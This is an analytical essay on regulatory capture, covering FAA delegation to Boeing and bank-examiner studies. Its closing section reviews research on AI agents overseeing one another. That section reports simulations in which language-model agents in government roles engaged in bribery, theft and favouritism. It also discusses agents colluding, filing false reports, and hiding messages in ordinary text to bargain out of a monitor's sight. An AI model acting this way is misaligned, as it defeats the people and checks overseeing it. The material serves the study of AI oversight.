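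In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's certification unit, and it assigns its own safety advisers to unit members. Companies must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA may not delegate certain findings on critical systems until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond. According to HSToday, the law also allows larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members.

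These provisions address specific failures in the MAX case, so they are more substantial than the edits of 1996. Putting them into practice took time. The chairs of the House Transportation Committee (2021) urged the FAA to apply the law without delay. In an audit published two months after the law passed, the inspector general found that FAA engineers at the Boeing oversight office still struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing the company. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general called for changes beyond those the FAA had already made.

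The law also required an expert panel to review Boeing's certification unit. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish members through their pay or by ranking them for furloughs. Representatives approved by the FAA answer to the agency as well as to Boeing, but Boeing still sets their salaries.

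By then another 737 MAX had failed in flight. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft with 177 people on board. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plug had lacked four bolts. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded the work.

This was a failure of manufacturing, not of design approval as with MCAS, but it happened after the FAA had taken back one of Boeing's powers. Besides approving designs, the FAA issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, and it had often let Boeing's representatives do this. Since 2019 it had issued the certificates for every new 737 MAX itself. It did not catch the missing bolts either, because interior panels covered the plug and no record showed that anyone had opened it.

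In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and also blamed ineffective oversight by the FAA. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, had told the Senate a year earlier that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on checking paperwork. After the accident the FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

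### How the work returns to the company

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA authority for three years from June 2025. That September, it proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Later that month, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787.

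The FAA had a reasonable explanation for the seemingly odd timing. Its inspectors could spend less time on final certificates and more watching production, where the door-plug fault had begun. The agency had a limited number of inspectors, so it had to leave some checks to the company to make others itself.

The manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft's design first and in the most detail, so the regulator can check it fastest by using their work. Each delegated review gives the manufacturer's engineers more experience than the regulator's. When the next design arrives, the regulator has fewer people who could review it without help and more reason to delegate. More and more of the regulator's work can move back to the companies it oversees, even if it remains legally independent and no official favours them.

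A law that restricts delegation can slow the return of oversight to the manufacturer, but the regulator also needs enough engineers who can recognise when a company has described something new as something old. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) notes that Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general's own office were already identifying problems with Boeing's ODA programme while the FAA was certifying the MAX, but the FAA could not tell from these problems that MCAS was the system to examine.

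Under the September 2025 arrangement, Boeing and the FAA issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. This keeps FAA inspectors in practice and lets the agency compare the faults it finds with those that Boeing's representatives report. The comparison resembles the back-checks on auditors in Gujarat, where a second team measured the same chimney, but it is weaker because only one of the two issues each aircraft's final certificate. A fault that Boeing misses in its own week may not be found until the aircraft is in service.

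## Bank examiners: what distance from the bank does to oversight

Boeing's authorised representatives were close to the aircraft they certified because they worked for the manufacturer. Bank examiners work for the government, but they spend much of their time among the people they oversee. They visit the bank, read its loan files and question its managers, and some have desks at the largest American banks.

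A simple comparison of banks with nearby examiners and banks with distant ones would be misleading, because supervisors watch risky banks more closely and banks can to some extent choose their supervisor. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a bank's condition changes who examines it or from where.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

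An American bank can get its charter, or licence, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve for members of the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for other banks. Both supervisors often used to examine a bank in the same year. The Riegle Act of 1994 aimed to reduce this burden, and state and federal examiners now take turns examining most sound state banks. The examinations take place every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks.

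*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares what the two kinds of examiner decided at the same banks between 1996 and 2010. After each examination, the examiners score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The score, known as CAMELS, sums up the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It helps determine how much the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

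The fixed schedule determines whether state or federal examiners come next, which makes this a natural experiment: neither group should examine banks in worse condition on average. The researchers also compared each bank only with itself, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks.

Federal examiners were much stricter than state examiners. They made 62 per cent of the downgrades and only 45 per cent of the upgrades. They also made 69 per cent of the downgrades to a score of 3 or worse, which signals at least moderate concern. The gap was widest for the management score, which depends most on the examiner's judgement. On average, a bank's score worsened by about 0.07 points after its first federal examination, and the next state examination reversed about 0.05 of that.

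Banks also held more capital, acknowledged more bad loans and reported lower profits under federal supervision, though their lending did not grow more slowly. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so banks seem to have prepared for stricter examinations.

The federal examiners could have been too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened later. In states with a wider gap between state and federal scores, more banks failed, and banks had repaid less of the government money they received in the 2008 crisis. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation wider was 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank", one with a score of 4 or 5.

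This evidence is weaker than the comparison of scores, because states did not get lenient regulators according to a preset calendar. The 2013 version's abstract says that the inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, but in the published version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) say only that it "may" do so. Researchers still use the rotation to study such consequences. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) treats it as a source of chance variation in how strictly examiners judged banks early in the 2008 crisis, when banks that looked troubled began to attract more scrutiny.

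Agarwal and colleagues also studied the start of the rotation by matching state banks with similar national banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had not changed. Once state and federal examiners began taking turns, the state banks received better scores and held slightly less capital than the matched institutions. In the bribery models, a second overseer helps because either of the two can expose a violation. Under rotation, each overseer supervises the bank alone for a year or more, and the lenient one can partly undo the strict one's work.

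### Why the state examiners were softer

This study measures differences between the examiners' agencies, not physical distance, because both kinds of examiner visit the bank. Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for those differences.

One explanation is that state regulators care more about the local economy than federal regulators do. A harsh score can lead to a closure or a takeover by an out-of-state bank, which may cost local jobs and credit. The results support this explanation best, because state examiners were most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal scores was about 50 per cent wider. A similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20 per cent.

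State regulators may also lack skill or money. The gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budgets on training and in states with more experienced examiners. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

The remaining explanation for leniency is corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank. Leniency was not consistently related to several measures of corruption in state government. The researchers also collected examiners' CVs from a networking website to see how many later moved into finance. States where more examiners did so were stricter, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners traded leniency for jobs.

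Agarwal and colleagues take these moves as a sign that banks hire able examiners. That is plausible, but it makes the measure hard to interpret, because the same number reflects both an examiner's ability and the temptation of a bank job. State averages could also hide individual examiners who went easy on a future employer.

Fees may also influence state regulators. State departments charge banks according to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. State regulators were especially lenient towards larger banks, which pay more. But larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so this result fits all three explanations.

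The clearest result concerns loyalty to the local economy. A state regulator who protects jobs during a recession may believe that this serves the public, and voters in the state may agree. But if a bank later fails, people elsewhere bear part of the cost, because a national fund insures its deposits. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the banks had brought it about, but either way it makes the regulator less reliable for everyone outside the state.

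### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, asked an outsider to investigate its failings. Beim (2014), a finance professor at Columbia University, told the Senate that William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, had called him in the late spring of 2009. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Dudley gave him unlimited access on the condition that the results stay secret, and Beim interviewed dozens of employees.

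His report described supervisors who noticed problems but did little about them. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) says that some had offices inside the major banks, and that many were reluctant to press for changes. They said it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and their own managers did not support them. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* recounts that resident examiners needed good relationships with bankers to do their jobs and often thought "a non-confrontational style" would help.

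This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described. One supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase "regulatory capture", according to a commentary by ICBA, *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). ICBA is a trade association of small banks that has long complained of favours to large ones.

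Beim interviewed people at a single institution after a disaster and had no comparison group of examiners who worked outside the banks, so he could not show how much of the deference came from sitting inside them. Much of what he heard concerned problems in the New York Fed's own hierarchy, which moving the examiners to another building would not have changed. Examiners feared contradicting their superiors, and managers sought consensus through layers of review that weakened the findings.

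Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the Fed dismissed her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of the recordings in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The supervisors questioned Goldman about the deal but did not stop it.

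Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed denied firing her for her findings, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without a trial. The recordings illustrate the deference Beim described, but they come from one team, and Segarra and the journalists chose the parts the public heard. Segarra worked close to Goldman without becoming deferential, although she was there for only seven months.

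### A supervisor's office moves to Dallas

The best evidence of what happens without supervisors comes from savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mainly made home loans. In the early 1980s, twelve regional bodies called Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the thrifts. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and in September 1983 its head office moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas.

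Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned, including its chief, because the move happened within months and the relocation packages were meagre. Most of those who stayed were clerical staff or assistants. The two remaining field supervisors had almost 500 thrifts to watch and divided the district between them by geography. Later in the decade, supervisors normally had no more than three thrifts each.

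A separate group of federal examiners, who mainly checked the thrifts' books, lost fewer people, but examinations per thrift still fell by 28 per cent. Many of the remaining examinations lasted only part of a day. Supervision did not recover until early 1986, when the other districts agreed to lend 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort.

The timing of the move had little to do with the thrifts' condition. Texas politicians had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas's congressional delegation had blocked the move until its influence weakened. The official reason was that Dallas had better transport links. The timing matters because a bad economy could both make banks riskier and reduce supervision, as Manela (2018) pointed out when discussing the paper at a conference.

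Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district with those elsewhere, which operated under the same rules. After controlling for local conditions, they found that the share of assets in riskier property investments rose about 3.5 percentage points more in the district, averaged over the period after the move. By the end of 1985 the difference was more than 7 points. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster.

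These thrifts looked slightly safer because their reported capital rose relative to their assets, but the rise came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere, which a regulator relying on the headline ratio would have missed.

The researchers estimate that the extra risk caused roughly 24 additional failures, costing the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call this a naive calculation because it assumes that risk and failure were linked in the ninth district as they were in other districts. Failures there were also more expensive, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

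The district's economy is the most obvious rival explanation, because Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district and, like Arkansas, produced little oil. The Arkansas thrifts still took more risk. Commercial banks in the ninth district had different supervisors from the thrifts and showed no similar increase. However, Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make new kinds of risky loans, so losing supervisors might have mattered less under stricter rules.

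### Distance or lost staff?

The Dallas study does not clearly show that distance harms oversight, because the office moved closer to many of the thrifts in Texas, and its new airport connections made other parts of the district easier to reach. The obvious change for the worse was that the office lost almost all its supervisors.

Two further results suggest that the lost staff mattered more than the distance. Kandrac and Schlusche found no difference between the increase in risk at thrifts in Texas and at those in the rest of the district. If distance had been the main problem, the Texas thrifts should have increased their risk less. This is only a rough test of distance, because Texas is so large and they ran the comparison to check whether the state's property boom explained their results. The growth in risky lending also stopped when the borrowed staff arrived in 1986, even though these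 staff came from other districts and knew little about the thrifts.

The supervisors who resigned also took their knowledge of the thrifts with them. Kandrac and Schlusche think the borrowed staff might have done even better with it, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of losing their knowledge. It does show that supervisors who do not know the thrifts are much better than almost none.

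### When field offices close

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, came closer to testing the effect of distance itself. They studied the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks from headquarters in Washington and more than 60 field offices. They identified the offices' past locations from three decades of the agency's internal telephone directories.

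The OCC tends to close a small office when a larger one nearby loses business, and merges the two. Banks near the small office therefore get more distant examiners mostly because of what happened at the larger office. The researchers compared these banks with others in the same metropolitan area at the same time, so local economic conditions should have affected both groups.

After a closure, the affected banks' capital fell by 3.7 per cent relative to the others, according to the same researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017). For a bank with capital worth 8 per cent of its assets, that would be a fall to about 7.7 per cent. The banks paid the money out to shareholders rather than losing it, raising dividends by 10 per cent more than the comparison banks did. The effect appeared about a year after the closure and lasted for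 more than four years.

Failures also became slightly more common two to three years after a closure, by 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points per quarter. Loan losses did not rise measurably. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, report larger loan losses and more failures among affected banks during the 2008–09 crisis. They think nearby supervisors made banks recognise bad loans sooner, limited large payouts and gave useful advice.

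Gopalan and colleagues found the reverse pattern when an office opened. They also found that closures had no effect in the same places on state-chartered banks, which the OCC does not supervise. These results make a purely local cause unlikely, but they do not rule out a loss of staff or attention, as in Dallas. The researchers tried to hold resources constant by comparing banks that the same office supervised after the merger, but they acknowledge that the merged office might have spread its resources unevenly.

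Driving time tests the role of distance more directly. If distance matters, banks should respond more when a closure adds more to the examiners' journey. In the 2017 results, this relationship was not statistically significant when all banks were pooled, and it appeared consistently in only one size group. In the published version, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) still name proximity as a channel for the effect. Their evidence that closures made banks riskier is stronger than their evidence that the extra travel was the reason.

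The OCC's headquarters could already see each bank's capital in its quarterly reports. Nearby examiners can add what economists call soft information, which rarely appears in accounts, such as whether managers understand their own loans. They can also pressure managers in person.

These results are compatible with the leniency of state examiners. When the OCC closed an office, banks got more distant examiners from the same federal agency, whereas the switch from federal to state examiners changed the agency but examiners still came to the premises. An overseer can therefore benefit from being near the bank while its independence depends on superiors who are not tied to the local economy.

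Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any conflict of interest. This conclusion is reasonable for a field office whose examiners drive out to many banks, but it is less informative about examiners who spend years working inside one very large bank, the situation Beim described.

### Close examiners, distant decisions

American supervisors try to keep the knowledge gained from being close to a bank while limiting how much that closeness affects their decisions. The OCC planned to move its examiners out of the largest banks' offices but abandoned the plan during President Trump's first term. Examiners at these banks work under several other safeguards instead.

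- **Rotation.** The Federal Reserve and the OCC generally replace the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. This limits how attached an examiner can become to one bank, but each replacement has to learn a complicated business again.
- **Cooling-off periods.** Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who has recently had continuing responsibility for a bank may not take paid work from it for a year after leaving the agency. Congress acted after the OCC's former lead examiner at Riggs Bank had gone to work there.
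- **Central committees.** Since 2010 a committee with members from Washington and several regional Reserve Banks has overseen the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest and most complex banks. It reviews proposed ratings and compares the banks with one another.

The European Central Bank combines similar measures. Joint teams of its own staff and national supervisors examine the euro area's largest banks, and each team's leader usually comes from a different country than the bank. This should weaken the kind of local loyalty that Agarwal and colleagues found in American states.

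None of the four bank studies tested these safeguards directly. In the state results, future bank jobs did not explain the leniency, which gives little reason to expect much from cooling-off periods. But the state examiners mostly oversaw small banks, and a job at a Wall Street bank may be far more tempting. Even so, a one-year wait does nothing about an examiner who hopes to join a different bank and wants a reputation for being reasonable.

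A central committee is a more promising safeguard against personal closeness, because a bank that wins over its resident examiners still has to convince people who rarely meet its managers. It would also have made it harder for a single regional office to protect local banks. But Beim found that layers of review at the New York Fed had weakened examiners' findings. A committee could do the same if its members know less than the examiners and each can ask for more evidence. A record of the examiners' original recommendation would at least show where a finding became weaker.

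### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew about $42 billion. It was a state-chartered member of the Federal Reserve System, but far too large for the rotation that Agarwal and colleagues studied, so California's regulator and the San Francisco Fed supervised it together. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

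The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review and mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors. He also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not made it promptly fix the ones they did identify. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

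In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, and in August 2022 they began work on an agreement that would have required the bank to improve its risk management. The bank failed before they had lowered the rating or finished the agreement.

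Moving the examiners farther from the bank or closer to it would probably not have solved this problem. They had much of the information they needed, but according to the review, staff felt pressure to collect more evidence before acting and to reduce the burden on banks. Barr connected this pressure to a change in policy from the Federal Reserve's leaders in Washington. The bank's chief executive also sat on the San Francisco Fed's board until the bank failed, though such directors have no role in supervising individual banks.

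The review was the Federal Reserve's account of its own failure, and Barr had reasons to criticise a policy that his predecessor had introduced. Michelle Bowman, another member of the board, objected that the review was the work of a single board member and called for an independent review. But the dates of the findings and of the unfinished agreement do not depend on Barr's view of the policy, and they show a long delay between seeing a problem and acting on it.

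### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Bowman became vice chair for supervision in June 2025. That autumn she told the Federal Reserve's examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and give less attention to procedures and paperwork. The Fed also made it easier for a large bank to count as well managed despite one poor rating, and planned to cut its Washington board's supervision and regulation staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

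The OCC and the FDIC have moved in the same direction. In October 2025 they proposed to reserve examiners' formal criticisms mainly for violations of the law and practices that could cause material financial harm. They also proposed to stop examiners from considering reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank. Supporters say examiners used reputation risk to push banks to drop lawful customers. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Comment on Proposed Rule* that examiners should be free to consider every risk to a bank. Since January 2026 the OCC has also stopped applying fixed examination requirements to small banks beyond those set by law.

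The failure of Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for Bowman's approach. Examiners issued many findings about the bank's governance and controls, but they didn't issue a formal finding on the interest-rate risk that helped destroy it until four months before it failed. Examiners with fewer minor matters to pursue might have reached that risk sooner. But a higher threshold for formal criticism could also cause delay, because this kind of risk does little visible damage until interest rates rise.

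The effect of the staff cuts is harder to judge from past cases. The ninth district lost nearly all its field supervisors, whereas the Federal Reserve's cuts are much smaller and apply to Washington, not to the regional Reserve Banks that employ most examiners. The cuts could still affect oversight of the largest banks, because the central committees meant to correct for examiners' closeness to those banks depend partly on Washington staff.

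## Separated oversight among AI agents: designs and experiments

Researchers have proposed rules for AI agents that resemble those for bank examiners, such as rotation and outside review. But an AI overseer has no career to protect and may run on the same model as the agents it oversees. Many of the proposals are detailed, but few experiments have tested them.

### AgentCity's three branches

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a system of government for agents that belong to different owners. They worry that such agents could plan a job, carry it out and judge the result among themselves, while no human could see which rules they followed. Their remedy divides this work into three branches:

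- **Agents legislate.** They propose rules for a job, debate them and vote.
- **Software executes.** The agents' rules become smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. Anyone can read the contracts.
- **Humans adjudicate.** Every agent has a registered human owner, who can lose money if a panel of human adjudicators finds that the agent broke the rules.

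An agent can propose a way to divide a job into tasks, but the proposal needs at least five sponsors. An AI clerk called the Regulator publishes data on past performance, and the agents debate for up to three rounds. At least 60 per cent of them must then vote by ranking all the proposals. The winner is the proposal that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons. Software checks it against the system's constitution, and another clerk turns it into a contract.

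Agents then bid for the tasks. Price counts for 40 per cent of a bid's score, and the bidder's reputation and skills for the rest. Before anyone checks its work, an agent must file a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, so that any later change to the log can be detected. Software compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and freezes the task if something looks wrong.

The agents can make laws only about individual tasks, setting budgets, deadlines and quality standards for each. Humans write the underlying rules, including how votes work and how the system calculates reputation, so agents cannot vote to weaken the rules used to judge them.

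This resembles placement by function, since disputes about an agent's conduct go to a panel whose general task is adjudication, not to the agents that did the work.

### Overseers that the design assumes are honest

AgentCity depends on most owners being reasonable. Ruan and Zhang argue that owners who are held accountable for their agents' misconduct will control those agents, and that the whole population of agents will then behave well. They concede that a hostile majority of owners could take over law-making. If the adjudication branch also failed, the design would have no defence left.

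Even reasonable owners may not be enough, because they have little reason to correct pricing agents that keep prices high. Owners also have unequal voting power. Each agent has one vote, so someone with many agents can outvote several people with one each, although the deposit required for each agent makes this more expensive.

Four AI clerks run the legislative process. One of them, the Regulator, inspects procedures, supplies evidence for debates and limits how much work a single bidder can win. Clerks cannot vote or hold a financial stake, but Ruan and Zhang treat them as trustworthy in this version and do not analyse what would happen if someone corrupted one. They also assume that enough human adjudicators are competent and act in good faith. These assumptions exclude much of the problem of capture, which begins when an overseer stops being trustworthy.

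The adjudicators have some protection against bribery. The panel needs at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Nobody linked to a participating agent may serve. Each adjudicator puts down a deposit, and the deposits add up to the value of the job. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing a majority would cost 67 to 80 per cent of that value, which they say makes bribery economically irrational. With seven adjudicators, for example, they assume that a briber must pay five of them a seventh of the job's value each, or 71 per cent in total.

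But the bribe still pays if the briber stands to gain more than that amount. The calculation also assumes that a bribe has to match the deposit, which is true only if a corrupt adjudicator expects to lose the deposit. Taking away a deposit requires a two-thirds majority, so if the seven panel members hold that vote themselves, three corrupt members can block it. The design also includes a watchdog as a further safeguard.

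The system pays for governance rewards, insurance and some running costs with a 2 per cent fee on the agents' work and the deposits that misbehaving owners forfeit. Under the default settings it takes in $51,000 a month and spends $98,700, so the humans in charge would have to change the settings. If owners could move their agents to a cheaper market, pressure to keep fees low could also reduce the budget for oversight.

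### What the planned experiment can test

The April 2026 version of the paper reports no results. Ruan and Zhang say that their experiments are in progress and that a pilot with five agents and mock contracts showed them to be feasible.

In the main experiment, 200 agents will share a pool of resources and work through ten milestones in 200 rounds. Ruan and Zhang will make 60 per cent of the agents cooperative, 25 per cent self-interested and 15 per cent hostile. They will compare four conditions: no governance, rules given only as instructions to the agents, smart contracts without financial incentives, and the full system. They predict that the agents will complete more than 80 per cent of the milestones under the full system and less than 40 per cent without governance.

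Halfway through the experiment, Ruan and Zhang will add 15 hostile agents, including a bloc of five that submit identical rankings. Software will look for agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar. They acknowledge that identical rankings are the easiest form of collusion to detect, and that smaller groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape notice.

A program that follows fixed rules will stand in for the human panel, so the experiment leaves out bribery and bad judgement among the adjudicators. Even if all the predictions come true, the results will apply only to a system whose overseers are honest.

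### Corruption in simulated governments

In one experiment that produced results, the overseers themselves could misbehave. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave agents the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury, central bank, parliament or court. The agents read about the state of their simulated country, acted and sent messages to one another. A program called the game master passed on the messages and worked out the consequences of each action, without introducing any corruption of its own.

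The researchers compared three forms of government. They named them after political systems but stress that none represents a real country.

- **Federal:** 28 agents with formally separate branches. They include a president, 15 departments, independent regulators, a two-chamber congress, an audit office and courts.
- **Communist:** 21 agents with power concentrated in a general secretary, a politburo and a central committee. A planning authority directs the economy, and there are also courts and a national assembly.
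- **Socialist:** 23 agents with an elected government and parliament, a constitutional court, an electoral commission, and bodies that represent workers and cooperatives.

Each condition used one of six models for all the agents: GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or one of four sizes of Qwen3.5. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the transcripts in 28,112 segments. It checked for abuse of public authority for private benefit, sorted any cases it found into 14 categories and scored their severity.

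A run counted as a governance failure if the judge flagged at least one segment with enough confidence and a high enough score. It counted as core corruption if a flagged segment fell into one of eight categories, such as bribery, theft or favouritism. Severe core corruption also required a severity score of at least 4 out of 5. The table gives the percentage of runs that met each of these three definitions, in that order.

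| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 / 75 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 41.7 / 16.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 / 70 / 60 | 70 / 50 / 30 | 90 / 60 / 50 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100 / 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 / 80 | 90 / 70 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

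### Did structure matter more than the model?

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model was so corrupt that its rates could hardly rise further. The results for Claude and GPT-5-mini largely support this conclusion. Claude's rate of governance failure was 10 per cent in the socialist system and 80 per cent in the federal one, where it differed from GPT-5-mini's by only 5 percentage points.

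The conclusion is weaker across all six models. In the socialist system, replacing Qwen3.5-2B with Claude would have cut governance failures from 100 to 10 per cent, a larger difference than changing the system of government made for any model. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm the effect of structure, citing Qwen3.5-4B, which was corrupt in every run. But the larger Qwen3.5-9B did somewhat better, and Claude and GPT-5-mini, which are probably more capable than either, did much better.

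The federal results do not support the idea that formally separate branches prevent corruption. With both Claude and GPT-5-mini, the federal system did worse than the socialist one. With Claude, it also did worse than the communist system, where power was most concentrated.

However, the three systems also differed in their economies and in the number and roles of their agents. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru credit the socialist system's low rates to distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal system had both too. The experiment therefore suggests that a government's set-up affects how its agents behave, but it does not isolate the effect of separation.

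The differences are also imprecise, because each condition had only 8 to 12 runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude's failure rate in the federal system runs from 44 to 97.5 per cent. Counting a whole run as a failure because of one segment also makes the results sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the segments came evenly from the 180 runs in the table, each run had about 156 of them. A judge that flagged one innocent segment in 500 would then mark about a quarter of clean runs as failures. Claude's low rates in the socialist system suggest that false alarms were rare there, but they could have been more common in other conditions.

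The researchers saw a broadly similar pattern when they removed the political labels for GPT-5-mini, and again in a simulated stock market, but they give no rates for these tests. They also say light safeguards reduce the risk in some settings, but they mark their tests of individual safeguards as not run. Regulatory capture was one of the judge's 14 categories, but the paper gives no separate rate for it, so it does not show how often the simulated regulators came to serve those they regulated.

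### Rules borrowed from human institutions

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects the measures that people use against cartels and corrupt deals, and suggests an equivalent of each for AI agents. One measure is to separate oversight from operation. For example, the team that trains agents to perform well should not decide how much evidence of collusion triggers a penalty. Outside auditors should also review the agents' behaviour periodically.

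Another measure is rotation. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing the overseeing agents, their model versions or the groups of agents that work together.

They tested none of these ideas and report no results for either separation or rotation, but they describe other researchers' evidence for two further measures. In simulations by Chica, Guo and Lerman, pricing programs almost stopped colluding once they faced a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average. Keppo and colleagues found that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied. Both results concern collusion among competitors, not between an overseer and the agents it oversees.

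Rotation may achieve less with agents than with people. A new bank examiner has different experience and friends from the last one. A new copy of the same model may not remember a side deal the old copy made, but it could accept the same offer again. Switching to a different model would help more, if that model does not have the same weakness.

Penalties raise a similar difficulty, because an owner can very easily copy, modify or restart an agent, which lets the agent shed a bad record. AgentCity deals with this by penalising the human owner.

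Idowu and colleagues would also reward the first agent to report a collusive deal. The principal in the bribery example used the same method to keep two overseers honest, but that example assumed that the overseers could not invent evidence or bargain with each other. AI agents might be able to do both. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could file false reports against competitors, and that checking a report can take substantial resources when it rests on a model's internal workings. Other researchers have shown that language models can hide messages in ordinary text, so two overseers might bargain secretly even if their owners monitored everything they wrote to each other.

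### When overseers share a model

Unlike two human officials, two AI overseers in separate institutions can be copies of the same model. How much this weakens oversight depends on how closely their mistakes are correlated. If two checkers each miss a share p of all violations, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where ρ, the correlation between their misses, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same violations. Suppose that each checker misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of violations get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 5.5 per cent, and with a correlation of 1 it is 10 per cent, so the second checker adds nothing.

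Ruan and Zhang recognise this problem in AgentCity. For valuable tasks, several agents do the same work and the system compares their results. Ruan and Zhang expect the correlation between agents to approach 1 if they all use the same model, so agreement would be little evidence that the results were right. They recommend using models from several providers but do not report how much this would lower the correlation. Idowu and colleagues note that similar designs and shared training data can make agents behave alike without any coordination, so using several providers may not be enough.

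Shared models also make collusion harder to identify. AgentCity checks for agents whose votes are unusually similar, but honest agents built on the same model might also vote alike. A strict threshold could lead to honest agents being punished, and a lenient one could miss real collusion. Idowu and colleagues argue that sharing a model also makes agents more likely to settle on the same collusive strategy without exchanging messages, but they do not measure this effect.

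In the corruption experiment, the courts, the audit office and the president were separate on paper but all ran on the same model. A useful follow-up would give the overseeing institutions a different model and test whether they stopped more corruption. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the federal system's checks failed because of its structure or because its overseers made judgments too similar to those of the agents they oversaw.

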